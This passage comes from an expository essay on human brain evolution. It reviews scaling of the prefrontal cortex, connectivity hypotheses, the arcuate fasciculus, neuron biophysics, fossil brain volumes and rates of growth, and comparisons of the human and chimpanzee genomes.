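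Smaers and colleagues fit three parallel lines rather than a single steep one, with separate lines for humans, great apes and other primates. The prefrontal cortex increases with the reference region at the same rate in each group, but for a given size of reference region it is larger in great apes than in other primates, and larger still in humans. This model fits their data better than one line does, but the data include few large-brained species. Their clearest result comes from data that Brodmann published over a century ago, which cover nine species, only one of them a great ape and one human. When they compare prefrontal grey matter with the rest of the cortex, the human excess is clear in Brodmann's data (p = 0.007) but falls just short of the usual significance threshold in their own (p = 0.061). They say their own data underestimate the human prefrontal cortex, which could explain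 the weaker result.

Smaers and colleagues find that prefrontal expansion relative to frontal motor areas occurred in the common ancestors of all apes, 30 to 19 million years ago. Relative to primary visual cortex, it began in the ancestors of great apes, 19 to 15 million years ago. They place the expansion in the human lineage only when they compare prefrontal cortex with other association areas, the regions that combine information from several senses. Gabi and colleagues cannot test these dates because their sample contained no apes other than humans, according to the list in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* (Neuroscience News, 2016).

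White matter is a better candidate for a change specific to humans. Donahue and colleagues found that the region in front of the corpus callosum had 0.68 cm³ of white matter for each cubic centimetre of grey matter in humans and 0.46 in chimpanzees. The ratio for the whole cortex was about the same in both species, 0.87 in humans and 0.89 in chimpanzees, so a general effect of size does not explain why the front part changed, although Barton and Montgomery suggest that a larger brain may need extra white matter there just to keep distant regions connected. Donahue and colleagues mention several possible causes, including more fibres arriving from elsewhere, thicker fibres and more branching. Volume scans cannot distinguish more incoming fibres, which would mean different wiring, from thicker ones, which might only keep signals fast over longer distances.

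### Parts that grow together and parts that grow separately

The dispute depends on how freely evolution can change one part of a brain without changing the others. In concerted evolution, parts grow together because they share a developmental schedule, while in mosaic evolution, selection changes them separately.

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued for concerted evolution in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995). They found that the sizes of most brain parts in mammals can be predicted closely from the size of the whole brain. They proposed that embryos of different species produce the neurons of different brain parts in much the same order, and that the parts which finish last grow most when the schedule lengthens. Suppose the progenitor cells (dividing cells that give rise to neurons) of one region double 10 times and those of a later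 region double 15 times. If the whole schedule becomes 20 per cent longer, the early region gains two doublings and becomes four times as large, while the later region gains three and becomes eight times as large. This single change in timing alters the brain's proportions without a separate change to the later region.

The neocortex finishes developing late, so this mechanism would favour its growth in any large brain. It could also explain why the frontal cortex follows a steep scaling rule across many primates. Concerted growth makes rapid enlargement easy because selection can act on the timing of the whole brain's development instead of adjusting each part separately.

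Robert Barton and Paul Harvey made the opposing case in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals* (2000). They found that brain parts that work together tend to change size together, even after allowing for changes elsewhere in the brain. Selection for a particular ability could therefore enlarge one system more than others. The two processes are compatible. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* (2014) reports that several groups of mammals still share the same relation between a brain structure's mass and its number of neurons, while other groups departed from it at particular branches of the family tree.

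Concerted growth alone would be hard to reconcile with large differences in how much regions expanded, unless those differences follow from brain size. In the chimpanzee-to-human comparison of *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* (2019), parts of the frontal cortex expanded up to 4.0-fold and the right inferior parietal lobe 3.7-fold, while areas for movement and touch expanded only 1.2- to 1.4-fold. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) reports that frontal, parietal and temporal association regions take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques, with chimpanzees in between. This result is also open to Barton and Montgomery's objection because it concerns shares of the whole brain. But both studies suggest that association cortex expanded in several lobes, which makes the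 prefrontal cortex look less like a special case.

### How enlargement can rewire a brain

Even if evolution only made some parts of the brain larger, the wiring might change as a result. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon developed this idea, often called displacement, in *The Symbolic Species* (1997). Growing nerve fibres compete for space on the cells they reach, and those that fail to form useful connections tend to withdraw. A region that sends more fibres will therefore form more connections, at the expense of smaller regions. The genome need not contain a new wiring plan for this to happen.

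Deacon applied this idea to speech. In humans, some fibres run directly from the motor cortex to the brainstem cells that control the larynx, a connection that monkeys seem to lack. As the cortex enlarged, its connections to these cells might have replaced those of older circuits. Smaers and colleagues describe a similar process in which an enlarged area connects to new targets or takes a larger share of its old ones. They suggest the pathway between the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum as a likely example.

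Gabi's result limits this explanation, because competition depends on the number of fibres rather than on volume. If the prefrontal cortex has the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in monkeys, it has no obvious numerical advantage over the rest of the cortex. Displacement better explains the connections between the cortex and the brainstem, because the cortex as a whole has grown much more than the brainstem.

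Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed a different mechanism in *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013). In the embryo, chemical signals spread from certain places in the developing cortex and help set the identity of each area, while fibres from the senses help organise the primary sensory areas. Buckner and Krienen compare these influences to tethers. When the cortex expands, the primary areas stay tied to their signals and inputs, but the areas between them end up further from both. These areas are freed from the usual chain of sensory processing, so they connect mainly with each other and form the widespread networks humans use for memory, planning and thinking about other people.

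The tethering hypothesis correctly predicts more expansion in association areas than in primary ones. Selection for better planning or social understanding would produce the same pattern, though, so the maps do not show that tethering caused it. A sharper test would be to enlarge an animal's cortex without adding any instructions about wiring and see whether its association areas formed more connections with each other. If they did, a layout that looked new could come from the old instructions acting on a larger cortex.

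### Fibre tracts and the arcuate fasciculus

Researchers mostly use diffusion MRI to compare long-range wiring. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a scanner can measure the direction of its movement at each point, and software can join these directions into likely paths. The method also works on dead brains, which makes it useful for studying apes. But it does not trace individual fibres, and it can miss small bundles or show paths that do not exist where bundles cross.

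Most attention has gone to the arcuate fasciculus, a tract that curves from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe and links areas humans need for language. James Rilling and colleagues compared it in humans, chimpanzees and macaques in *The evolution of the arcuate fasciculus revealed with comparative DTI* (2008). In humans it had a large branch to the middle and lower parts of the temporal lobe, where damage often impairs the understanding of words. This branch was much smaller or absent in the other two species, which made it one of the best candidates for a new structure in the human brain.

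Yannick Becker and colleagues weakened that claim in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees as a potential structural precursor of the language network* (2025). Their high-resolution scans of post-mortem chimpanzee brains showed that the arcuate fasciculus does reach the middle temporal gyrus, though the connection is weaker than in humans. Earlier scans had probably missed much of it. If the finding holds, hominins strengthened a connection they had inherited.

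Scale alone probably does not explain that strengthening. In *Cross-species cortical alignment identifies different types of anatomical reorganization in the primate temporal lobe* (2020), Nicole Eichert and colleagues matched the cortex of macaques, chimpanzees and humans by its content of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. They then predicted where each tract would end if cortical areas had only expanded and shifted. The predictions worked for several tracts but not for the arcuate fasciculus, whose endings in humans spread further than predicted. Broca's area, a speech region near the tract's frontal end, also appears to have grown disproportionately. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that it is six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, whereas cortical grey matter as a whole is only about four times as large by Donahue's figures.

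So the arcuate fasciculus seems to be a case of substantial tuning. A stronger link between existing areas may well have mattered for language, and a scaling account that allows only for more neurons would leave it out. But this link gives little support to the idea of a wholly new language organ. We cannot tell from the scans whether the tract carries innate knowledge of grammar or just gives a general learner better access to sounds, meanings and plans.

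### Single neurons

The human cortex also has more grey matter per neuron than the chimpanzee cortex. Neuroscience News gives chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons and humans 16 billion, while cortical grey matter is 3.8 times as large in humans. On these figures, humans have 1.4 to 1.7 times as much grey matter per cortical neuron. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization or Wire Volume Minimization* (2015) reports that dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive most signals, take up about a third of cortical grey matter in mammals of any brain size. Human cortical neurons should therefore have larger dendrites than chimpanzee ones.

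Direct comparisons support this. According to *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution*, human prefrontal neurons have significantly longer and more branched dendrites than those of chimpanzees. Semendeferi and colleagues (2011) found in *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole* that the arrangement of neurons at the very front of the brain differs between humans and apes. They suggest that human evolution widened the space for connections between neurons there. Donahue and colleagues note that monkeys also have more elaborate dendrites in prefrontal than in early visual cortex, so some of the pattern is older than hominins.

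Larger dendrites can hold more synapses. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005) argues that synapses are about equally dense in the cortex of different mammals, while neurons become sparser as brains grow. If so, the number of synapses per neuron rises with roughly the cube root of brain volume. A brain 3.8 times as large should then have about 1.6 times as many synapses per neuron, which fits the human figures well. But under the scaling rule for the primate cortex, which has an exponent of 1.087, each neuron should have only about 1.1 times as much room. The larger size of human neurons therefore looks like a result of brain size if the general mammalian rule applies, but like tuning beyond what brain size predicts if the primate rule does.

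Synapses may also work differently in humans. In *High bandwidth synaptic communication and frequency tracking in human neocortex* (2014), Guilherme Testa-Silva and colleagues found that human synapses recovered about three to four times faster than mouse synapses after repeated use. Faster recovery lets a synapse transmit rapid sequences of signals more accurately. The human tissue came from brain surgery, as in most such work, and equivalent tissue from living chimpanzees is almost never available. A difference between humans and mice may have arisen at any time since their lineages separated, which was long before hominins existed.

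The same limitation affects the best-known finding about the electrical properties of human neurons. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2021), in *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, recorded from large neurons in a deep layer of the cortex in ten species, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. They studied ion channels, the pores through which electric current enters and leaves a cell. When a dendrite's width doubles, its surface area per unit of volume halves. In nine species, larger neurons made up for this by having more channels per unit of surface area. As *Beyond scaling* (2026) explains, a cubic millimetre of cortex therefore had about the same capacity to carry current in all nine.

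Human neurons had fewer channels than this rule predicts. Having fewer could save energy, since cells use energy to pump back the ions that flow through the channels, and it could change how a neuron combines its inputs. *Beyond scaling* treats the human exception as the key to one of four types of brain architecture, each with its own way of meeting the demands of learning, which is a large claim to base on one measurement. The channels themselves are old, so a change in their number adjusts an existing feature, even if it has large effects on computation. The only other primates in the sample were marmosets and macaques, so the change could have happened in early apes, more than 15 million years before the first hominins.

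## Fossil skulls and the pace of brain enlargement

Fossil skulls can show when the brain grew larger within the human lineage and roughly how fast, which comparisons between living species cannot do because humans are the lineage's only survivors. The speed matters because growth too fast for ordinary natural selection would need an unusual explanation.

### Measuring and dating skulls

Brains almost never fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull. Traditionally, they made a cast of that space, called an endocast, and measured how much water it displaced. They now more often scan the skull with X-rays and calculate the volume by computer. The space also holds membranes, fluid and blood vessels, so its volume is slightly larger than the brain's.

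Most fossil skulls are broken or crushed, so researchers have to reconstruct the missing parts before measuring the volume. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, cite a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 cm³ by water displacement and 959 cm³ by scanning. But they think the condition of the skull usually causes more error than the choice of method.

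Geologists usually date the sediment around a fossil rather than the bone, for example by measuring radioactive decay in layers of volcanic ash. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) puts the typical standard error at 5 to 8 per cent of the age. The date of a skull about 2 million years old could therefore easily be wrong by 100,000 to 160,000 years.

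Such errors make it hard to tell a sudden jump from gradual growth, but they matter less for the total increase. If the first and last volumes in a series were each wrong by 10 per cent, in opposite directions, a true tripling would look like either a 2.5-fold or a 3.7-fold increase.

### From 450 to 1,500 cm³

The table gives average volumes from Tattersall and colleagues. A chimpanzee averages 405 cm³.

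| Group | Approximate age | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 cm³ | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years | 446 cm³ | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years | 609 cm³ | 6 |
| Hominins from Dmanisi, Georgia | 1.8 million years | 640 cm³ | 5 |
| *Homo ergaster*, Kenya | 1.6 to 1.5 million years | 825 cm³ | 4 |
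| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 to 0.1 million years | 959 cm³ | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years | 1,227 cm³ | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 years | 1,415 cm³ | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 45,000 to 12,000 years | 1,499 cm³ | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | present | 1,330 cm³ | over 500 |

For more than half of its history, the human lineage had brains about the size of an ape's. Average brain size then rose to 3.4 times that of *A. afarensis* in people of the late Ice Age, and is 3.0 times that of *A. afarensis* in living people. Many of the early averages depend on a handful of skulls, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

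Hominins were flaking stone before this growth, more than 2.8 million years ago. Tattersall and colleagues point out that australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, show no clear increase in brain size afterwards. If the researchers are right that flaking stone is beyond living apes, hominins acquired at least one important ability with little or no extra brain tissue.

### Steady growth or jumps

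Researchers disagree about whether brains grew gradually within species or jumped in size when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to separate the two patterns statistically. They split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. For example, if a species has an average age of 1 million years, a skull that is 800,000 years old is 200,000 years younger than the average. The species averages help to test whether later species had larger brains, while the differences help to test whether later members of the same species did. They split body mass in the same way.

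Brains grew over time within species, even after allowing for body mass, while the average age of a species had no significant effect of its own. They also grew faster in later species, with slow growth in *Australopithecus africanus* and the fastest in Neanderthals.

Püschel and colleagues dealt with doubtful classifications by making 1,000 versions of the data. In each, they assigned disputed skulls at random to one of the species that experts had proposed for them, and varied the dates within their likely ranges. Merging *H. ergaster* with *H. erectus* did not change the result either. Their treatment of body mass is weaker. For the 184 skulls with no body mass, they drew one at random from estimates for the same species, matching period and region where they had enough fossils. Random values cannot show whether individuals with bigger brains also had bigger bodies. Some of the brain growth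 they found within species might therefore reflect larger bodies, although another method of estimating the missing masses gave similar results.

Tattersall and colleagues argue that most increases in hominin brain size came with new species, not through a single gradual trend, though they accept that later hominins generally had larger brains. East African skulls often assigned to *H. ergaster* show no consistent increase in brain size over about 800,000 years. Two from about 1.6 million years ago measure 804 and 848 cm³, one from 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago measures 1,067 cm³, and one from about 900,000 years ago measures only 700 to 800 cm³. *H. heidelbergensis* then appears with a much larger brain. Tattersall and colleagues do not correct for body size because it is usually unknown for individuals represented by fossil skulls.

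Part of this disagreement is about how to divide the fossils into species. In Java, average volume rises from 917 cm³ at Sangiran to 986 cm³ at Sambungmacan and 1,148 cm³ at the much younger site of Ngandong. If all these skulls belong to *H. erectus*, the increase happened within one species, but if the Ngandong people were a separate species, much of it counts as a difference between species. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that Andrew Du and colleagues found that 64 to 88 per cent of the overall trend arose within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised. Even the lower figure counts against the view that growth came mostly from new species.

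Gingerich avoids the problem of species boundaries by treating 233 skulls as one broad lineage. He leaves out the heavy-jawed australopiths and two small-brained late species, and does not correct for body size. When he groups the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, he finds little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, and then growth until almost the present. With periods of 50,000 years, however, he can no longer distinguish the two phases of growth from random change.

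Other analyses agree more on when growth began than on how it continued. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) fitted a line to 193 skulls, with bends at about 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. The later date has a standard error of 64,000 years. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that a model of accelerating growth towards larger brains fitted best, but only slightly better than a model of acceleration with no preferred direction.

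The evidence favours growth within species, but it cannot rule out short bursts. For a fossil 600,000 years old, a dating error of 5 to 8 per cent is 30,000 to 48,000 years, or more than 1,000 generations. Selection could have enlarged the brain gradually over 1,000 generations, and the change could still look like a sudden jump in the fossils.

### The rate of growth

Biologists use two units to compare rates of evolution. A darwin is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of a measurement per million years. Using logarithms measures proportional change, so an increase in brain volume from 400 to 800 cm³ counts as much as one from 700 to 1,400 cm³. A haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation, so it measures change relative to the existing variation among individuals.

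The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so a tripling over the standard window of 2.5 million years is

1.10 / 2.5 = 0.44 darwins.

Among living people, the standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent of the average, or 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. The tripling is therefore

1.10 / 0.10 = 11 standard deviations,

and over 100,000 generations the rate is

11 / 100,000 = 0.00011 standard deviations per generation.

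Growth from 450 to 1,350 cm³ at this pace adds an average of 0.009 cm³ per generation, far less than the differences between siblings. Gingerich's fit to his full series gives almost the same rate, 0.416 darwins. If all the growth happened during his two phases of increase, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate doubles to about 0.00023 standard deviations per generation.

Gingerich also gives a much higher figure, 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which he obtained by comparing every pair of dated samples and extrapolating the differences down to a single generation. This figure measures the size of fluctuations in either direction, not the pace of the long-term trend. At a steady 0.15 standard deviations per generation, the brain would have tripled in 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. Grouping the skulls into periods of 100,000 years cuts the figure to 0.009,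 so much of the higher figure probably comes from differences among individual skulls and errors in their dates.

### Fast compared with other mammals

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared the human rate with rates across 1,504 mammal species. They first had to work out how large a brain to expect for a given body. Biologists had usually assumed a power law, which becomes a straight line when both masses are on logarithmic scales. Earlier studies found that the slope of this line differed between groups of mammals and proposed various biological reasons. Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve fits better:

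log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × log(body)².

Here a, b and c are constants, and c is slightly negative, so brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large animals than in small ones. The same proportional increase in body mass comes with a brain increase about 44 per cent smaller in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A measure based on a straight line, such as the encephalization quotient, can therefore make large animals' brains seem unexpectedly small.

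Using this curve, they found that on the branch leading to humans, brain size relative to body size changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. Their model treats evolution as a kind of random walk, in which the typical size of a change over a given period grows with the square root of the rate. A rate 23 times as high therefore corresponds to changes about five times as large.

The human rate is exceptional, but other branches also have high rates. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, has a rate of about 21, and the one leading to elephants about 16. These rates count both increases and decreases, and humans stand out because their fast rate went with a large increase. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, one study found that sustained change in one direction best described only 5 per cent of 251 series of fossil measurements, and later methods raised this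 to 13 per cent. Most such episodes are probably much shorter than the one in hominins.

Hominins also continued an older trend. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size had been rising in primates for more than 55 million years, and that brain mass increased on over 80 per cent of primate branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65 per cent. Something that had long favoured larger brains in primates may therefore have acted more strongly in hominins. This trend fits the scaling and inherited-structure views well, but it is also consistent with hominins adding new circuits as their brains grew.

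### Slow compared with what selection can do

In *Evolving a Field* (2026), Roseman and Auerbach found that ordinary selection could have enlarged the brain as fast as it grew, and that the variation in brain size in *H. erectus* is not unusual for a primate. They therefore saw no need for some anthropologists' proposal that *H. erectus* had unusually flexible development, so that changes during individual lifetimes prepared the way for larger brains.

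They first considered genetic drift, the random change that arises because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. If drift acts alone, the variance of the possible changes in a trait, on the logarithmic scale, is

e × t / N.

Here t is the number of generations and N is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of breeding individuals. The evolvability, e, is the inherited variation in the trait divided by the square of its average. Roseman and Auerbach use 0.009 for e and 5,000 for N. Over the standard window, the variance is

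0.009 × 100,000 / 5,000 = 0.18.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.42, so a tripling is 2.6 standard deviations from no change. Drift alone would rarely produce so large an increase. Roseman and Auerbach use a somewhat shorter period and a larger increase, and obtain 3.4 standard deviations. A model that includes new mutations gives 2.1. Selection therefore probably contributed to the increase.

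It did not have to be strong. Dividing the proportional growth per generation by the evolvability gives the required strength of selection:

0.000011 / 0.009 ≈ 0.001.

A strength of 0.001 means that a person with a brain 10 per cent larger than average had about 0.01 per cent more offspring, or one extra child in every 10,000. In wild populations, the average strength of selection on body measurements is about 0.3. Roseman and Auerbach give 0.01 for the long-term trend, apparently because they used a rate in standard deviations where the formula requires a proportional change. The correction strengthens their conclusion. The value is an average, though, and strong selection for larger brains may have competed much of the time with disadvantages such as higher energy needs and difficult births.

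Brains can evolve much faster than hominin brains did. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy reveals costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9 per cent. If both groups changed equally, each changed by about 2 per cent per generation, roughly 2,000 times the average hominin rate. Large-brained females did better in a test of telling two symbols from four, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young.

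Two generations of breeding can use variation that is already present, and such a pace could not continue for long. But hominins had 100,000 generations and needed only a tiny fraction of that pace. Although their brains grew quickly compared with most mammal brains, they grew more slowly than selection allows. A primate brain could easily have tripled in the time available, which removes one possible objection to the scaling view. We can infer little from this about new structure, which would probably have needed many more genetic changes.

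The growth also does not show that selection favoured intelligence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe a model in which brains evolve to human size as a by-product of selection on fertility. Females in the model divide their energy between the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, and learn skills that help them obtain more energy. Selection acts directly only on the tissue that determines fertility, but brain size changes with it because of how the two develop. The model reproduces many features of brain and body growth in six hominin species. However, it assumes that brains help females obtain energy, so thinking still contributes to reproduction.

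### Small brains in recent species

Two late hominins did not follow the trend toward larger brains. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of 426 cm³ about 100,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 560 cm³ about 300,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues think both lineages had probably always had small brains. Weber treats *H. floresiensis* as a case of island dwarfism, in which a larger ancestor shrank after settling on an island. If that ancestor's brain was similar in size to those from Sangiran, brain volume more than halved.

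Archaeologists found simple stone tools and bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, with *H. floresiensis* fossils. *H. floresiensis* may have hunted these animals or scavenged them. Modern humans probably left the clearest traces of fire at the site. The tools alone are weak evidence against the idea that ability depends on brain size, because much earlier hominins with similar-sized brains probably also made tools.

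In 2023, Lee Berger and colleagues argued that *H. naledi* buried its dead, engraved rock and used fire deep inside a cave. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied that the evidence did not establish deliberate burial or show who had made the marks. Weber notes that no stone tools are associated with the species. By the primate scaling rule, *H. naledi*'s brain of about 500 cm³ would have had about as many neurons as a gorilla's. Good evidence of burial would therefore show that a hominin could behave in a strikingly human way without a human number of neurons, but the current claims are too uncertain to give that conclusion much support.

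### Changes in organisation and growth

An endocast can also preserve faint impressions of the grooves on the brain's surface. In *The primitive brain of early Homo* (2021), Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues compared these grooves with the seams between skull bones, because the two line up differently in apes and humans. They found that the frontal lobes of the Dmanisi hominins still had an ape-like arrangement. A more human arrangement appeared between about 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. Brains were already getting larger before then, since the Dmanisi brains were on average over 40 per cent larger than those of *A. afarensis*.

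A Kenyan skull supports this order of events. *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora* (2023) reports that a *Homo* specimen from about 1.9 million years ago had a primitive arrangement around Broca's area. *A Brain for Speech* reports that others had seen a more advanced Broca's area in another early Kenyan skull, KNM-ER 1470. The impressions that brains leave inside skulls are often faint, and experts frequently disagree about which groove they are seeing.

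Some parts of the frontal lobe may have changed before the brain grew. Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, identifies a groove in the upper prefrontal area of *Australopithecus* that is more human-like than ape-like. Ralph Holloway and colleagues, in *Endocast morphology of Homo naledi from the Dinaledi Chamber, South Africa* (2018), report some human-like features in the frontal lobes of the small-brained *H. naledi*. If these readings are correct, some changes in the brain's surface did not require a large brain. But a groove may have shifted because old areas grew unevenly or because new wiring developed, and researchers cannot tell which from an endocast.

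Brain growth in childhood may also have changed early. *From fossils to mind* (2023) reports that the brains of two *A. afarensis* infants from about 3.3 million years ago seem to have kept growing for longer after birth than a chimpanzee's. If so, hominins had a longer period of brain growth, and perhaps of learning, well before they had much larger brains. However, *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that one of these infants, the Dikika child, had completed a share of its brain growth within the chimpanzee range for its age, and two infants are too few to settle the question.

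The shape of the human brain continued to change after it had reached its present size. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cm³, but *From fossils to mind* reports that only skulls less than 35,000 years old fall within the range of rounded shapes seen today. Tattersall and colleagues argue that a reorganised brain made symbolic thought possible and that such thought needed less tissue, which they say explains why the average volume in their table falls by 11 per cent from the late Ice Age to the present. If they are right, a late change in organisation mattered more than size, as the new-structure view would predict. But late Ice Age people also had larger bodies, and the 29 skulls may include too many men. Even if the decline is real, it does not show that the remaining tissue worked in a new way.

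## How much DNA separates humans from chimpanzees

Skulls show how fast the hominin brain grew, but not how much new innate structure it gained as it grew. The genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees set a rough upper limit on that amount. DNA is a chain of chemical letters of four kinds, A, C, G and T, and one copy of the human genome is about 3 billion letters long.

The simplest kind of mutation replaces one letter in the chain with another. An insertion or deletion adds or removes letters, from one to many thousands. A segmental duplication copies a long stretch, occasionally with whole genes in it, to another place in the genome, and an inversion reverses a stretch. Chromosomes can also join, as happened when human chromosome 2 formed from two chromosomes that are still separate in chimpanzees.

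Researchers count these differences by aligning the two genomes, using software to pair each stretch of one with the matching stretch of the other. Single letters are then easy to compare, but some sequence has no clear match. The estimated difference between humans and chimpanzees is 1, 4 or 15 per cent, depending largely on whether researchers count that sequence.

### The 2005 comparison

The familiar figure of a 1 per cent difference comes from early comparisons of protein-coding DNA, a small part of the genome, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. The first comparison of nearly the whole genome was *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005), by the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium. It used a draft genome from Clint, a captive male chimpanzee of West African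 descent, and aligned about 2.4 billion DNA letters with the human genome. Of these, 1.23 per cent differed, which amounts to about 35 million differences across the genome. Some of these are at sites where humans or chimpanzees still vary among themselves, so the consortium estimated that the two species consistently differ at 1.06 per cent of letters or fewer.

Insertions and deletions numbered only about 5 million but affected about 90 million letters, or 3 per cent of both genomes. Most were tiny, but the roughly 70,000 longer than 80 letters contained nearly three quarters of the affected sequence. *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), a press release from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reported that the two genomes were 96 per cent identical, counting both kinds of difference.

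### The complete ape genomes

The 2005 draft was weakest in repetitive DNA, because a short piece of a repeated sequence fits in many places. Longer pieces are easier to place, and machines can now read more than 100,000 letters at a time. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) used them to produce nearly complete genomes for the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. It reports 215 of the 290 chromosomes from end to end without a gap.

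They found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align with another or did not align one-to-one. The highest figures come from comparisons between humans and gorillas. For chimpanzees, the supplement to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that 85 per cent of the human autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y) aligned one-to-one, which leaves 15 per cent that did not. Where the two genomes did align, about 1.3 per cent of the letters differed, much as in 2005. (One passage in the supplement gives 0.15 to 0.16 per cent for this difference. That looks like a misplaced decimal point, since the same passage gives 0.16 per cent for two human genomes.)

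It would be a mistake to read the 15 per cent as a difference in design, because two human genomes also fail to align in many places. The supplement compares one human genome with several others, using two alignment programs. The table shows how much of the human autosomes had no one-to-one match:

| Compared with | Progressive Cactus | Minigraph-Cactus |
|---|---|---|
| A second human | 11.0% | 6.8% |
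| Chimpanzee | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Gorilla | 15.5% | 12.4% |

The unmatched share of DNA depends heavily on the program used, but with either program it is only about 4 percentage points larger when a person's DNA is compared with a chimpanzee's than with another person's.

Some of the unmatched sequence is present in the chimpanzee genome. With the first program, 91 per cent of the human autosomes matched something in the chimpanzee genome, but 6 percentage points of that had no one-to-one match. If humans have two copies of a stretch of DNA and chimpanzees have one, at most one of the human copies can have a one-to-one match, even if all three are nearly identical.

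Much of the rest consists of satellites, short sequences repeated many times in a row. They make up 4.9 per cent of the Bornean orangutan's genome and 13 per cent of the gorilla's. Many chimpanzee chromosomes have blocks of a 32-letter repeat near their ends that humans lack, and these blocks average nearly 5 million letters. The length of such blocks can change greatly without obvious harm. In bonobos, the repeat arrays at about half of the centromeres (the places where a dividing cell takes hold of its chromosomes) average 110,000 letters, while those at the others average 3.6 million, and both kinds seem to work.

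Yoo and colleagues found that at least 99 per cent of human genes have counterparts in the other apes. In a separate search of 19,244 primate genes, only six were largely restricted to humans.

Segmental duplications are the unaligned DNA most likely to matter for the brain. About 42 million letters of duplicated sequence are specific to humans, compared with 70 million for gorillas and 100 million for the orangutan lineage. The human duplications include extra copies of genes that researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex, such as *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2C*. Yoo and colleagues argue from such cases that duplication and rearrangement have been underrated, and that subtle changes in gene regulation may not be the main reason ape species differ. A few influential genes make duplications worth studying, but the amount of duplicated DNA is a poor guide to its importance, since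 the orangutan lineage has more than twice as much as humans.

### The functional fraction of the genome

Most of the genome can change without affecting the animal. An estimate of how much new structure hominins could have added therefore depends on how much DNA is functional, meaning that selection tends to remove changes to it.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions to estimate how much of the human genome is functional. In non-functional DNA, these changes accumulate at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable pattern. In functional DNA, selection removes most of them, which leaves more long, uninterrupted stretches than chance would. From this excess, Rands and colleagues calculated that humans and mice share about 69 million letters of functional DNA, while humans and horses, whose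 genomes have diverged less, share about 111 million. Extrapolating to zero divergence, they estimated that about 250 million letters are functional in humans today, or 8.2 per cent of the genome, with a likely range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent.

An earlier study, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint Using GERP++*, aligned the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and estimated that about 7 per cent of human DNA is under selective constraint. Much higher figures, such as 80 per cent, include all DNA that shows some biochemical activity, whether or not losing it would matter.

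Functional DNA also turns over, as old stretches lose their function and new ones gain one. Protein-coding DNA does this very slowly, but noncoding functional DNA, which includes the switches that control genes, does it much faster. In the model that Rands and colleagues use, the share of noncoding functional DNA that is still functional in both of two species is

e^(−2.48 × d),

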